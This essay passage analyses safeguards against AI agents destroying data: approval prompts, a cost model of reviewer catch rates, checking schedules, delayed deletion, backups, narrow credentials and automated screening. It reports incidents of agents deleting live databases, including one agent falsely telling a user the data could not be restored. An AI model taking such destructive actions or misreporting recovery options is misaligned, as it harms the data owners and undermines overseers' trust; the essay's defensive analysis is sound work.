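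The approval also has to apply to one action on one target. If an engineer logs in with her security key at nine o'clock and the agent can use her session until five, she has not approved a volume deletion that the agent requests at noon. The API should link her approval to the volume's identifier and reject it for any other volume. She can still approve the request without reading it, because a person can touch a security key as absently as she clicks "OK".

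A confirmation dialog that an agent can answer itself is mostly an extra step. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) tested seven interface design principles with agents as the users and found that adding confirmation raised the cost of completing the tasks. Gao used small and mid-sized models and did not measure whether confirmation made the agents safer. One of the resulting design rules is to prefer reversible actions over confirmation.

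A required text field in an API can still catch some errors if it works like molly-guard's hostname prompt. Suppose Railway's API had required the caller to name the intended environment in each deletion request. If the agent really had assumed it was deleting a staging volume, it might have entered "staging", and the API could have rejected the request because the volume belonged to production. The check would fail if the agent copied the environment from the volume's own record, just as a person can copy a name from the screen.

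### Approval in advance

Many agent programs let users approve commands before the agent has proposed them. An auto-approve flag approves every command in a session, while an allow-rule approves every command that fits a pattern. The PocketOS deletion used curl, a general program for sending web requests. A user might well allow all curl commands so the agent can download documentation, and that rule would also let the deletion run. Crane doesn't say whether he had such a rule.

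People write allow-rules before there is a specific target to check. Such a rule may be sensible for reading files or running tests, but it should not count as approval for a particular deletion. If the API itself enforces approval, a flag in the agent's program cannot bypass it.

Review steps can also fail in products designed for agents. Abdelwahab says Railway's built-in agent prepares all destructive operations for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has confirmed the report. If it is accurate, either the agent bypassed the review or the customer approved the change without noticing the deletion.

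### What one prompt is worth

Requiring a person's approval costs time whether or not the action is harmful. A simple model compares that cost with the losses that the prompt prevents:

net benefit per prompt = p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·r·w

Here p is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, d is the catch rate, L is the loss a catch prevents, and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. The last term covers false rejections, where r is the share of safe actions the reviewer refuses and w is the cost of each refusal.

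Suppose a wrong deletion costs $20,000 and answering a prompt costs $0.25, which is 15 seconds of the time of someone who costs $60 an hour. Take the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's testers, and assume for now that nobody refuses a safe action. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, the prompt is clearly worthwhile:

0.001 × 0.136 × $20,000 − $0.25 = $2.47

If one in 100,000 actions is harmful, the same prompt costs about $0.22 more than it saves. It breaks even when p = c/(d·L), or about one harmful action in 10,900.

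The catch rate is the only measured input, and it comes from people whose own data was not at risk. The other figures are illustrative. A team can replace them with its own, but p will be hard to estimate because the team may have seen only one harmful proposal or none.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a confirmation prompt is worth keeping even when reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions. The team would spend about $1,840 of reviewers' time for each $20,000 loss it prevented. If one action in 100,000 were harmful, it would spend about $184,000 to prevent the same loss.

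False rejections add to the cost of each prompt. If reviewers refuse 3% of safe actions and each refusal wastes ten minutes, worth $10, the added cost is about $0.30 per prompt. The prompt then breaks even when about one action in 5,000 is harmful.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a wrong deletion would cost $2 million, the prompt yields an average gain of $2.47 even when only one action in 100,000 is harmful. That average understates the danger to a small company, which may not survive even one such loss.

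### How extra prompts weaken the others

The calculation so far uses a fixed catch rate, but among Anthropic's testers the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With one harmful action in 10,000, the same prompt for the same action, with the same possible loss, gains $0.09 at the higher rate and loses $0.15 at the lower one.

A rough curve through those two figures, with n as the number of earlier prompts in the session, is:

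d(n) = 0.17 × e^(−0.0245n)

Another prompt stops being worthwhile when p·d(n)·L falls to c. This happens after about 13 prompts if one action in 10,000 is harmful and after about 107 if one in 1,000 is, although the second figure is well beyond the range with clear data. The testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, so the real d(n) curve could be flatter.

Even these limits are too generous, because each prompt also lowers the catch rate for later ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day. Two are deletions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and the other 98 are routine, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. For simplicity, assume that a harmful action of either kind costs $20,000.

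| Policy | Catch rate | Gain on the 2 deletions | Gain on the 98 routine actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the deletions only | 17% | $6.30 | None | $6.30 |
| Prompt for everything | 5% | $1.50 | −$24.40 | −$22.90 |

Most of the difference is wasted time. But prompting for everything also reduces the value of the protection on deletions by $4.80, because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time they appear. Adding prompts as a precaution can therefore leave a team less protected against bad deletions.

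The example assumes that the lower catch rate applies to all 100 prompts and that the higher rate holds at two prompts a day. Nobody has tested the second assumption, and fewer prompts brought no visible benefit in Yan's experiment.

### When to check a task with many steps

When an agent carries out a long series of steps, a person can check the work after each step, at the end, or at points in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the checking schedule that takes the least time. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the result was wrong, the participants usually went back to the start, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

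The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. If a person has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error)·T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m)·[diagnose + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

T\*(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once the person has verified step x, and the sum runs over the steps from i + 1 to j. A computer works backwards from the last step, trying each possible next check and keeping the one that gives the shortest expected time to finish. Frequent checks take time but leave fewer steps to search and redo when something goes wrong.

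The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

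The best number of checks depends on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, it was best to check nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and only once, at the end, when it got 99% right.

Applying that last result to deletions would be dangerous. An agent that proposes one harmful deletion in 1,000 is more than 99% reliable, so under the model people would check only at the end, after the data is gone. This is because the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. It also assumes that a check always reveals an error, but in the first study people failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work should consider mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

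A team can still use the study to decide where to check reversible work. Early checks are also a good time to clear up a misunderstanding about the goal, before the agent deletes something because of it.

### Undo and delayed deletion

A person who answers a confirmation prompt has to predict what will go wrong. With undo, she only has to notice that something has gone wrong, which is often far easier. Crane, for example, contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. Undo also works for mistaken beliefs. The engineer who believes "orders-prod" is a leftover will find out she was wrong when the shop fails. This is a better argument for the Raskins' preference for undo than their claim that typing distracts people.

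Railway's dashboard schedules a volume's deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels within that time, the software restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. An error in the process resets the scheduled deletion, so a software fault is more likely to keep data than to lose it.

The delay has to be longer than people take to notice that data is missing. If someone deletes a volume on Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers needed their records on Saturday morning, but a company that uses a volume only on weekdays, or only for quarterly accounts, could lose it before anyone noticed.

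Delayed deletion of a volume also doesn't protect against a command that empties the database inside it. Software can't undo every action, either. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a manager at Rubrik, a data-protection company that sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, said that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse.

People also need to know that undo exists. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from written requests, deleted a customer's live database. The agent told him that the database couldn't be restored, but it was later recovered from saved checkpoints, according to IT Brew. A team should therefore get recovery instructions from a source other than the agent that caused the loss.

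Undo lowers the value of a prompt, because the prompt then protects only against losses that can't be undone. If delayed deletion recovers the data in 90% of cases, the average loss falls from $20,000 to $2,000. With one harmful action in 1,000 and a catch rate of 13.6%, the prompt's net benefit falls from $2.47 to $0.02.

### Separate backups and narrow credentials

Backups help with losses that people notice after the undo period, and with data that an agent has overwritten rather than deleted. They don't contain anything written since the last copy. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped a database after confusing the live system with the test system, and that the backups restored only part of the data. An agent can also delete a backup if its credentials allow it, so backups should be in an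 account that the agent can't access.

Narrow credentials prevent some errors without anyone having to read or notice anything. If the shop's agent has a token that works only in the test environment, the API will reject a request to delete "orders-prod" however convincing the agent's explanation is. After its agent deleted the live database, Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode, according to Fortune (2025).

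A narrow token can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong test volume. It also offers little protection if there is a broader token in a nearby file, as at PocketOS. Teams have to find and remove those broader tokens too, and people in a hurry tend to create whichever token clears the error message.

### A second approver and automated screening

A second approver can catch an error that comes from one person's false belief, which is why Hawaii's emergency agency now requires two officers. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6% of harmful actions, two of them catch:

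1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 25.4%

If the second reviewer makes the same errors as the first, the rate stays at 13.6% and the reviewing effort doubles. Two colleagues who read the same explanation from the same agent are probably closer to this case, as Skitka's pairs were. The second reviewer should therefore name the volume the team wants to delete before seeing the agent's choice or the first reviewer's answer.

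Automated screening can reduce the number of prompts and increase the share that are for harmful actions. For example, if 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a classifier flags 89% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the safe ones, people will see about 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and nearly one in five will be for a harmful action. Anthropic's classifier had these rates in two separate tests.

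Blocking the flagged actions outright stops about nine of the ten harmful ones, while sending them to reviewers who catch only 13.6% of harmful actions stops about one. Reviewers who know that one flagged action in five is harmful should do better, but nobody has measured by how much. It seems safer to block the clearest violations without letting reviewers override the block, and to ask reviewers about the uncertain cases.

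| Safeguard | What it can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Undo or delayed deletion | Any wrong deletion that someone notices in time | Losses that people notice too late, payments and other outside actions |
| Separate backups | Late discoveries, overwritten data | Data newer than the last copy, backups that the agent can delete |
| Narrow credentials | Every action outside the permitted area | Wrong targets inside that area, broader credentials left in files |
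| Second approver | Errors that come from one person's belief | Colleagues who rely on the same explanation |
| Automated screening | Clear violations, even late in a long session | Subtle errors, flagged actions that a person then approves |

### A design for the online shop

The shop's team should start by moving its two volumes into separate environments and renaming the test copy, for example to "test-orders-copy". They should then give the agent a token that works only in the test environment. If the agent confuses the volumes again and tries to delete "orders-prod", the API will reject the request, so nobody has to notice a missing "-test".

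In the test environment, the agent can delete volumes without a prompt. Suppose replacing a test volume costs $50 and the agent picks the wrong one in 1% of cases. If approvers catch 13.6% of these errors, a prompt would prevent an average of $0.07 in losses per deletion and cost $0.25. A seven-day undo period and a daily list of deletions are a better use of the team's time.

When an engineer already knows which volumes should be deleted, she lists their names in the task before the agent starts. The software that runs the agent checks each deletion against her list and blocks any that isn't on it. This works like a prompt that requires her to type the target's name, except that she gives the names only once, before the agent can influence her.

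Deleting a live volume should be possible, but slow. The API accepts a request from any account but doesn't act on it until two people have approved it with their own security keys. It also blocks the deletion while a running service is using the volume. To delete "orders-prod", someone would first have to disconnect the shop from it, and customers would probably start complaining before the deletion could begin.

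The approval page first asks each person to type the name of the volume the team wants to delete, without showing the name in the request. If the names match, the page shows the facts a reviewer needs, such as when the shop last wrote an order to the volume and which services have used it this week. These facts come from the cloud provider's records, not from the agent. If the names don't match, the page cancels the request and shows both names, so the engineer can find out whether she or the agent was wrong.

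If both people spend five minutes on this, it costs $10. Suppose one request in 50 is wrong and they catch half of the wrong ones. The check then prevents an average loss of $200 per request, or $20 if undo would recover the data nine times out of ten. It is worth doing in both cases, and it is so rare that the reviewers have little chance to get used to it.

After approval, the volume stays recoverable for 30 days, and only an administrator with a security key can shorten that period. The API applies the same rules to requests with missing information. A daily backup goes to a different provider, whose password is not on any machine the agent uses, and the team restores a copy every few months to check that it works.

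Suppose the engineer who believes the shop has moved to a new database asks to delete "orders-prod". She types the name correctly, because she means to delete that volume. The API refuses because the shop is still connected to the volume. If she disconnects the shop, checkout stops working and she learns that the move never finished. If a fault in the shop hides the failure, the page may still show that the last order arrived two minutes before she disconnected it, and her colleague may know that the move is unfinished. If they both miss the problem, they have 30 days to notice that the orders are gone.
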